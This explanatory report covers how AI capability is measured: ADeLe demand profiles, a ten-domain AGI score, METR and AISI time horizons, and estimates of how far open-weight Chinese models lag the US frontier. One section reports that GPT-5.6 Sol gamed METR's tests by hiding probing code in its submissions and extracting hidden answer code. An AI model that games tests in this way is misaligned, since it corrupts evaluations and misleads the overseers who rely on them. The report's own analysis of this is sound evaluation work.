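On familiar tasks, the ratings did no better than the trained language model, but they lost less accuracy on new benchmarks, which is good evidence that they capture something general about what makes questions hard for language models. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for a wider audience, gives an accuracy of about 88% for models such as GPT-4o and says the method works even on unfamiliar tasks. The figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which is not the percentage of predictions that were right. GPT-4o's AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.83.

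These predictors use the 18 demand ratings and the guessing rating directly, so their success is better evidence for the ratings than for the profile as a summary of a model. Zhou and colleagues also found that six of the ratings predicted nearly as well as the full set. Someone who only wants to forecast success on similar questions may need more than one number but fewer than 18.

The predictions were worse for OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study. Their AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. The researchers think this was partly because the collection had too few questions hard enough for o1, a shortage that matters more for the much stronger models released since. The first version of ADeLe also covers only text, so it can't yet compare people and models at seeing, moving or using tools over a long job. No people took the test, and their place on the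 scales is still based on the rule of thumb.

### Turning a profile back into one number

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) combine a profile of abilities into a single percentage. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They score AI in ten domains drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of factor analysis. Each domain is worth ten points, and 100 points means AGI.

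| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 in every domain, so it scores higher under almost any weights. The totals depend much more on the weights. If long-term memory storage counted for half the total and the other domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score about 32% and GPT-4 would score 15%. Without that domain, they would score about 63% and 30%.

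Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth. Fixing the domains in advance also stops a developer from claiming AGI based on a few favourable tests. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) distinguishes the theory behind the domains, which is older than the argument about AGI, from the later decisions about how to adapt and weight the tests for AI. Evidence that the ten domains describe people well doesn't show that each should count for a tenth of an AI model's score.

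It doesn't show that the domains suit AI models, either. Zhou and colleagues think we learn little about AI from measuring working memory and processing speed, which make up a fifth of the percentage. Lewis points out that a developer can make the same model answer faster by giving it more computing power, although few people would say this made it more intelligent.

An average can also hide a complete gap. A system with full marks in nine domains and none in memory storage would score 90%, but it couldn't remember a colleague's preferences from one week to the next. The percentage also doesn't reflect ability above the adult standard. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so a successor that proved new theorems would earn no more points there. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score doesn't directly predict automation or economic effects. The score is better for measuring how many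 ordinary human abilities a system has than for comparing the strongest systems.

Averaging an ADeLe profile would cause a similar problem. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system's average ability is 2.25 and the task's average demand is only 1.25, but they predict failure because the task demands 4 on the second scale, where the system's ability is 2. For a specific task, though, the predictor can give a single useful number, the probability that the system will succeed. It learns from past results how much each demand matters, so nobody has to choose one set of weights for every purpose.

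## METR's time horizon in different kinds of work

METR also predicts a model's chance of success on a task, but only from the time a skilled person needs to finish it. The time horizon is the task length, measured in that human time, at which a model succeeds half the time, so it measures difficulty rather than how long a model can work unattended. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

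The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program checks the answers. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as possible, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. Each model tries every task six times. Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reports that the current set has 228 tasks and that about four people typically attempted each one. METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate of the time.

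METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = σ(β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon and β is the slope. This is almost the same equation as Epoch's, except that METR measures each task's difficulty with a stopwatch instead of estimating it from the models' scores. The average slope in METR's original data was about 0.6, so doubling the length of a task divided the odds of success by about 1.8. With that slope, a model with a horizon of one hour would succeed at about 65% of half-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks. It would reach 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

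These percentages are averages over tasks of similar length. In METR's example, a GPT-5 agent had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A "two-hour task" is one that takes two hours for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, since the people METR times don't already know the code. It must also be a single piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each take one.

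### The latest values and their upper limit

GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has one of 719 minutes, or about 12 hours. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview, giving its horizon only as at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The longest tasks take a person about 30 hours, and METR can't locate the 50% point well unless a model fails a fair number of tasks. When Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the data in October, Mythos Preview was still the last model in the series.

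A model can also get a lower time horizon by doing better on very short tasks. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis changed Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes, and its horizon fell by about 25%. The extra successes made the fitted curve steeper, so it dropped below 50% success at a shorter task length.

METR (2026) found that the time horizon has doubled about every seven months (196 days) since 2019, whether METR used the original tasks throughout or its larger new set for models from 2023 onwards. Since late 2024, the time horizon has doubled about every four months.

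### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

All of these figures come from software and closely related work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks that had published scores for many models and for which METR could find or estimate human times. METR ran almost no new tests. Where a benchmark had separate scores for easy and hard questions, METR estimated both the horizon and the slope. Where it had only an overall score, METR assumed the slope was 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce that score.

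| Kind of work | Horizon of the best models, early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, competition maths, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla's system) | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |

In maths, the time horizon on a mock version of an American school competition was doubling about every three months. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

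Computer use was about two years behind software. Part of the gap may have come from poor tools, since OSWorld's designers had traced 75% of failures on it, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, to inaccurate mouse clicks. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* shows how uneven models were at the time. The best ones scored a little over 40% on OSWorld, whose tasks took people a median of about 112 seconds, but they could quickly find information in texts that most people would need days to read.

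A time horizon makes little sense for some kinds of work. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but only because a video's length has little to do with how hard the question is. METR left a benchmark out of the main comparison if doubling the task length changed the odds of success by less than a factor of 1.28 for more than half the models.

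METR warns that any single benchmark's result is noisy. Many of the human times are rough estimates. For the maths competition, METR divided the exam's three hours among 15 questions, assuming that the longest took five times as long as the shortest. Several horizons lie outside the range of task lengths in the benchmark. METR also expects benchmarks to be easier for models than real work in the same domain, because nearly all of them use tasks that are easy to score. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, require skills that hardly appear in any of the nine benchmarks.

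### Newer figures for cybersecurity, maths and office work

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked time horizons in cybersecurity, using tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a computer system. It measures the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's 50%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a doubling time of eight months as of November 2025 and 4.7 months as of February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above both trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

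The tests limit each model to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per task. AISI chose this limit to keep results comparable over time, and acknowledges that it understates what models can do. Without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. Even with it, Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. The trend up to February is more secure, since leaving out any one model still gives a doubling time of between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The doubling time is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated for METR's software tasks at the same 80% standard.

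Two other estimates for cybersecurity have similar growth rates but very different levels. Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, reported a 50% horizon of 6 minutes for the best models in mid-2025, doubling about every five months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, later found a horizon of about three hours for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, and a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, the horizon would grow less than threefold in eight months, but the two estimates differ by a factor of 30. Most of the difference must come from the choice of tasks, the human timings and the way the researchers ran the models.

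*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) studies 50 mathematical puzzles from a website whose members solve them by programming. The best models had horizons of roughly 2.5 to 4.3 hours in April 2026, with a doubling time of about 75 days. The human times come from the five fastest solvers of each problem, so an average good solver would probably need longer. If ordinary solvers took three times as long on every problem, the horizons would triple and the doubling time would stay the same.

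In office work, models' odds of success fall less steeply with task length than in METR's data. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 ratings from experienced workers, who judged whether a manager would accept a model's answer without edits. The answers covered more than 6,000 wholly or partly text-based tasks from a US government list of occupations. The odds of success were only about a quarter lower for tasks ten times as long. The same calculation on METR's data gives odds about two-thirds lower.

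On these tasks, the length that models could handle at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than on METR's tasks. Yet success rates rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. Success rates on these tasks fall only slightly as tasks get longer, so a small rise in success rate corresponds to a large increase in length. Suppose a model improves at every length, so that it completes 65% of the tasks at a length where it used to complete 60%. The longest task it can do with 60% reliability becomes about six times as long on these office tasks, but only 1.6 times as long if success falls with length as steeply as in METR's data. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate.

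The study found no reliable relationship between task length and success in about half of the occupational groups. Models produced acceptable answers to 49.8% of legal tasks, with no clear difference between short and long ones, so a 50% horizon for legal work could be minutes or weeks. However, the study excluded some of what makes long jobs hard. Each prompt contained all the information needed, answers were limited to 700 words, and models didn't have to open files or deal with colleagues.

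### Level, growth rate and forecasts

Time horizons differ greatly between domains, even between kinds of work done on a computer. Growth rates for software, maths, computer use and cybersecurity are much closer together, with doubling times mostly between two and six months, while growth in driving is far slower. The smaller differences in growth rate may have nothing to do with the domains, since AISI's own estimate of the doubling time nearly halved in three months.

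Time horizons also depend on test conditions. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates horizons for models that have to answer without first writing out their reasoning. These horizons doubled every 246 to 387 days, depending on the domain, although the estimates for individual domains were noisy.

If horizons in two domains grow at the same rate and differ only in level, a forecaster can use one series for both by adding a delay. A horizon 40 to 100 times shorter is five to seven doublings behind. At four months per doubling, the delay is about two years, which matches METR's estimate for computer use in 2025. Different growth rates are a bigger problem because the gap keeps widening. Growing from a one-minute horizon to an eight-hour one takes about nine doublings, which is three years at four months each and 15 years at 20 months each.

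*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) forecasts from METR's series alone. It extends the trend to estimate when models would reach horizons of a workday, a workweek, a month and a 2,000-hour workyear, leaving out models with horizons above 16 hours. Its margins of error cover the choice of models but not the choice of tasks. Even within this series, the dates depend heavily on the assumed rate. Going from a workday to a workyear takes about eight doublings, or 32 months at the recent rate and 56 months at the rate since 2019. A model that reached a workyear horizon on METR's tasks could still be well short of that at computer use.

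### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR produced three very different time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from the same test runs. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer.

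| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest value is close to Opus 4.6's. 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, which is about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling.

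None of the three rules shows what Sol could have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure may mark a task as beyond the model when it could have done the task but took a shortcut. Counting it as success gives the model credit for passing a check without doing the work. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data on several long tasks, which are the most informative for a model this strong. This is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five working years.

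METR doesn't regard any of the values as a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. METR also thinks the wording of the prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. The result therefore depends partly on the harness, as it does for GPT-6 Astra.

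### Whether twice the horizon means twice the capability

A doubled time horizon does not necessarily mean doubled capability, even though hours have a true zero and can be doubled. Lewis points out that Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and that Opus 4.6's is 426 minutes longer. If the horizon measured capability directly, that one version step would be a greater advance than all earlier progress in AI combined.

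He admits that this criticism may be unfair. Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend, its margin of error is wide, and on the 80% horizon the same step is only about 40% as large as all the progress before it. But the problem would recur with other models, because each time a quantity doubles, it gains more than in all its previous doublings combined. The step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 also exceeds all the progress before it, on both the 50% and the 80% horizon.

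The conclusion no longer holds if equal multiples of the horizon count as equal steps. The horizon doubled about 6.2 times between GPT-4 (4 minutes) and Opus 4.5 (293 minutes), and another 1.3 times between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so the latest step is about a fifth the size of the earlier one. One reason to prefer this scale, according to Lewis, is that the time people need for a task seems to grow exponentially with its difficulty. A maths PhD student might answer an exam question in an hour that would take Lewis weeks with the textbooks, but few would say that the student is hundreds of times better at maths. METR found a similar effect when its engineers did tasks from their own code about ten times faster than the people it had hired. If human times grow this way, steady gains in a model's ability will produce exponential growth in its horizon.

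Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor doesn't always represent the same gain in ability either. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve relating the time tasks take humans to their difficulty for AI, and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They also calculated an ability score for each model without converting difficulty back into time. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly matched METR's published trend on its logarithmic axis. METR's graph may thus show models' relative ability on software tasks more accurately than the time horizons it is meant to show.

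Employers pay by the hour, so hours are a reasonable unit for valuing a single task. A model that can do tasks twice as long may be worth about twice as much, whatever has happened to its intelligence, but its total value also depends on how much work exists at each length. A firm whose tasks nearly all take under an hour gains little when the time horizon goes from five hours to ten, unless the model also becomes more reliable on short tasks.

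Lewis thinks the reply helps only a little, because horizons have been a poor guide to economic effects even in software. Horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, while METR's studies of programmers using AI found effects ranging from a 20% loss of productivity to a 20% gain, with many caveats. Programmers have also told him that they no longer write code by hand, but the horizon stayed on its existing trend as their work changed.

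## How far DeepSeek V4 Pro is behind the American frontier

People who compare countries or companies often measure the difference in months. The *lag* is the time between a leader reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching it. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released V4 Pro in April 2026 as an *open-weight* model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it. Estimates that spring of how far such models were behind the best American ones ranged from about two months to eight. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own tests and found that V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models in general had been four months behind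 since January.

CAISI inferred the two-month figure from DeepSeek's scores. DeepSeek's own estimate, in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), is three to six months for reasoning alone. On reasoning benchmarks, V4 Pro beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were four and five months old, but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were about two months old.

### What the four-month estimate counted

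Epoch compared open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on its index and found the last date on which the record-holder was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it re-estimated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark scores. If the open-weight model scored higher than an older record-holder in at least 5% of these runs, Epoch counted it as having caught up with that model.

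This rule favours the trailing model, especially when the scores are uncertain, because a wide margin of error makes it easier for that model to come out ahead 5% of the time. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. The average gap on the index was 8 points, which the frontier takes nearly seven months to gain at its recent rate of about 14 points a year, so the stricter rule fits the gap better.

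The estimated lag also depends on which American model's release it is counted from. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 in Epoch's May data. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0, and Gemini 3 Pro, from November, scored 153.5. The lag is eight months counting from GPT-5, which is slightly closer in score, and five months counting from Gemini 3 Pro, which scored higher than Kimi K2.6. CAISI used the first method when it compared V4 Pro with GPT-5, but it also fitted trend lines to the two countries' best models and found the American line about eight months ahead.

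### CAISI's method

CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains. It used a simpler form of item response theory than Epoch does, with a separate difficulty for every task but the same slope for all of them. A more capable model's odds of success are therefore higher by the same factor on every task. When two models attempt the same tasks, their scores depend only on their weighted number of successes, so they can succeed at quite different tasks and still get the same score.

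Each domain had equal weight, split equally among its benchmarks. V4 Pro was tested on one cyber benchmark and one abstract reasoning benchmark, so each counted for a fifth of the total, while each of the three maths benchmarks counted for a fifteenth.

Two of the tests were not public. One was a restricted set of visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The other was PortBench, which CAISI built to test whether a model can rewrite a command-line tool in a different programming language. CAISI says it committed to all the benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which V4 Pro did badly.

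On multi-step tasks, every model used the same simple harness and had a fixed token budget. The budget was up to a million tokens on PortBench and the cyber challenges, and half a million on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. Each token a model wrote counted as one token against the budget, and each token it read counted as a fraction of one.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | Odds ratio, GPT-5.5 to V4 Pro |
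|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 5.2 |
| PortBench (software) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 4.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 74% | 1.5 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 72% | 74% | 1.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% | 2.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | 46% | 4.4 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (maths) | 100% | 92% | 97% | No finite value |
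| PUMaC 2024 (maths) | 96% | 95% | 96% | 1.0 |
| SMT 2025 (maths) | 99% | 94% | 96% | 4.1 |
| Overall score | 1260 | 999 | 800 | 14 |

The last column is a ratio of odds. GPT-5.5 solved 71% of the cyber challenges, which is odds of 71 to 29, or 2.45. V4 Pro solved 32%, which is odds of 0.47, and 2.45 divided by 0.47 is 5.2. These ratios are sensitive to rounding when scores are near 100%. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) later gave the two GPQA scores to one decimal place, as 95.5% and 90.4%, which lowers the ratio from 2.7 to 2.3.

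On CAISI's overall scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points, so its odds on any given task should be about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, so if the errors are independent, the true factor is probably between about 11 and 18.

### Why the averages show smaller gaps

None of the finite benchmark ratios is close to 14. That could happen even if GPT-5.5 had 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of success on every task. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks are easy and half are hard. The weaker model has odds of 14 to 1 on each easy task and 1 to 196 on each hard one, and the stronger model has 14 times those odds.

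| Tasks | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 93.3% | 99.5% |
| Hard half | 0.5% | 6.7% |
| Average | 46.9% | 53.1% |

The odds calculated from the two averages differ by a factor of only about 1.3, the same as on FrontierScience. Both models pass nearly all the easy tasks and fail nearly all the hard ones, so only a few tasks separate them. If every task were equally difficult and the weaker model solved 21% of them, the stronger one would solve 79%, and the odds calculated from the averages would differ by the full factor of 14.

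A low ratio can therefore mean that a benchmark's tasks vary widely in difficulty, or that V4 Pro is closer to the frontier in that kind of work. The averages alone can't distinguish the two. CAISI's equation assumes that GPT-5.5's advantage is as large in science as in cyber work, and someone would have to check that task by task.

### Three benchmarks behind the disagreement

In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) trace most of the gap CAISI found to three benchmarks and object to each. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of the cyber challenges and estimated the rest. PortBench is private, so outsiders can't inspect it. CAISI also scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. Under CAISI's weighting, these three tests made up half of V4 Pro's total.

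CAISI's table supports their diagnosis. V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on the three disputed tests. On the other six benchmarks, it beats Opus 4.6 four times and loses twice, by five points on SWE-Bench Verified and one on GPQA. Judged on those six alone, V4 Pro would seem about level with a model released two months before it, as DeepSeek's scores also suggest.

This doesn't show which group of tests gives the better answer. Developers can tune their models for public benchmarks, which would make V4 Pro look stronger on familiar tests than on new work. Epoch thinks its four-month estimate may be too short for this reason. *How far behind are open models*, a study posted on LessWrong, compared separate sets of public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch's estimate would give CAISI's eight months, but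 the two used different tests, so the match could be a coincidence.

The same study warns that private tests can overstate the gap, because people often run open models through outside companies that may serve them badly. This is less of a worry for V4 Pro, which CAISI ran on servers it controlled after reproducing DeepSeek's published GPQA score. Tuning for public tests also can't fully explain the gap, because V4 Pro did worst on CAISI's cyber challenges, which CAISI describes as a public benchmark. V4 Pro may be weaker at long or unfamiliar technical work than at exam questions.

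Brand and Lambert also criticise CAISI's harness. Developers train models to work in harnesses such as Claude Code and OpenCode, but CAISI gave every model only basic command-line access and a fixed number of tokens. They think a fair comparison would use each model's preferred harness and prompts written for it. Better harnesses would probably raise every model's scores, but they would narrow the gap only if V4 Pro gained more than GPT-5.5. Brand believes open models are closer to the frontier than Lambert does. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, which addresses the charge of picking favourable results but not the criticism of its harness.

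In his earlier essay, *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) objects to expressing the gap as a single distance, because that hides which capabilities the open models have matched.

### One model with five lags

The measured lag depended even more clearly on the test for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai, another Chinese company, released in June 2026. CAISI found that its overall capability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, but that its cyber capability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. For the cyber comparison, CAISI fitted a separate scale to cyber benchmarks alone.

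AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on 70 short tasks, each testing a specific cyber skill such as finding a flaw in a website, and on a set of simulated networks. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the short tasks. On one network, which takes 32 steps to attack and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks and can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked a cyber skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

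*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives a fifth estimate, based on the first closed model to reach GLM-5.2's score on Artificial Analysis's general index.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closest match | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex | 4 |
| AISI, attacks on simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
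| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |

CAISI's overall results put V4 Pro eight months behind the American frontier and GLM-5.2 six months behind, but much of China's apparent progress may come from the tests. On the seven benchmarks outside cyber that both models took, their scores differ by about two points at most, and V4 Pro is ahead on PortBench. On the cyber challenges, GLM-5.2 scored 39% and V4 Pro 32%. The July scale also left out ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's worst results, and added a new cyber benchmark. For the maths tests, CAISI used prompt wording supplied by Z.ai, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it.

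On AISI's short tasks, V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which put it about five months behind. On the simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been at the cyber frontier. The range of four to seven months was still shorter than the lags of six to ten months that AISI had measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

Comparing the models at equal token budgets also leaves out a large difference in price. On short tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost $0.28, at the developers' advertised prices. A customer could run V4 Pro more than 40 times for the price of one attempt by Opus 4.5. At equal cost, V4 Pro's lag would be shorter on tasks where repeated attempts help and someone can recognise a correct answer, but on harder tasks the extra attempts may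 all fail.

### Kimi K3 and the later estimates

Moonshot released its next model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluator Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, wrote that the model had overturned the conventional wisdom that Chinese AI lags six to eight months behind American AI.

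*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after the release, found that Kimi K3 got to step 17 of the 32-step network on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. In a test based on 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the best models did so for about 20 of the flaws. The assessment was preliminary, and Kimi K3's place on CAISI's cyber scale has a wide margin of error because it came from that one benchmark. Even so, the difference between 0 and about 20 flaws is hard to attribute to chance.

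Both stories can be true, because designing a web page and breaking into a browser are different kinds of work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put the model at least four months behind overall, with a median guess of six. He added that the lag had shrunk in months, but that more progress now happened each month.

A lag measures how long ago the leaders reached a given score, not how far they have moved since. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 did, but by then Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. AISI also warned that although GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from February on cyber work, this didn't show how soon open models would match the jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

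Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that by October the best open-weight model on its cyber index, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the frontier. Open models were also about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. These figures are at the upper end of AISI's earlier range, as expected if the April jumps were hard to match, but Epoch used different tests.

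### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

The best-known case of rapid catching up is DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, released four months after OpenAI's o1-preview came out in September 2024. In a newsletter the month R1 was released, Epoch described it as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of results on WeirdML, calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model but finds that it didn't fully catch up. The analysis also finds that open models had earlier taken more than a year to match GPT-4.

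OpenAI hadn't published its training method, but anyone could see from its product that reasoning models did much better at maths and programming. Knowing that an approach works saves a follower from spending time and computing power on approaches that don't, even if it has to work out the details alone. DeepSeek then published its own method, which made the work even easier for the next follower.

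However, four months isn't necessarily how long it takes to copy an idea. DeepSeek may have started work on reasoning models before September, and OpenAI must have had a working version of o1 before releasing it. Release dates also depend on when each company chose to publish. Epoch similarly cautions that its own estimates may understate how far behind a follower is, because closed laboratories don't always release their best models.

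### What DeepSeek shares with American laboratories

V4 Pro draws heavily on published research, much of it American. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a version of the Transformer, the design that Google researchers published in 2017. DeepSeek divided the work of training between chips using a method from Microsoft researchers, and updated most of the model's parameters with Muon, a published procedure that speeds up training. It tested the model on benchmarks from American researchers, including OpenAI's SimpleQA.

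American laboratories can also learn from DeepSeek. The company released V4 Pro's parameters on Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing models, along with some of the code it uses to run them, so American laboratories can study its new way of handling long documents. When the text is a million tokens long, V4 Pro needs 27% as much computation per new token as DeepSeek's previous model and a tenth of the memory for storing earlier text.

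DeepSeek can read closed laboratories' papers and pay to use their models, but it can't download the parameters of GPT-5.5 or get access to OpenAI's training data or unreleased systems. A follower can partly get around this by *distillation*, which means training its own model on another model's answers. Mowshowitz thinks Kimi K3 is somewhat distilled, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation as a possible reason for the model's weakness in cyber work. That would make sense if the leader's public model refuses dangerous requests, because a follower could then collect many good answers about web design but few about attacking browsers. The lag would then be shortest in the kinds of work that leaders let their public models do.

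DeepSeek also uses the word "distillation" for a step in its own training. It first trained separate specialist models for maths, programming, multi-step tasks and following instructions, then trained one model to imitate them all. V4 Pro is good at many things partly because DeepSeek worked on each one separately, which fits Burnham's "contingent" explanation of why benchmark scores rise together, at least for this developer.

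### Nvidia and Huawei chips

Chips are harder to share than papers, because American export controls restrict which Nvidia chips Chinese companies can buy. The main Chinese alternative, Huawei's Ascend, uses Huawei's own low-level software instead of Nvidia's CUDA. A mathematical description of a training method works on either company's chips, but a *kernel*, a small program written to run fast on a particular chip, usually has to be rewritten.

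DeepSeek V4 Pro is divided into many small networks called experts, and each piece of text goes to only a few of them. The experts are spread over many chips, which can waste time waiting for data from one another. DeepSeek wrote a kernel that handles the experts in small groups, so the chips calculate with one group while data for the next is still arriving. DeepSeek reports that in tests on Nvidia and Ascend chips, this scheme ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as a strong conventional version on ordinary workloads. It also works with slower connections between chips, which helps a company that can't always buy the best hardware.

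The version DeepSeek published, though, is written for CUDA. DeepSeek also checks new kernels against ones written by hand for Nvidia chips, and has matched its tools to Nvidia's so that both give exactly the same results. So in mid-2026, one of China's leading developers could run an important part of its model on Huawei chips but still treated Nvidia's software as the standard. A test of one component doesn't show which chips trained V4 Pro or how many other Chinese developers had switched by the end of the year.

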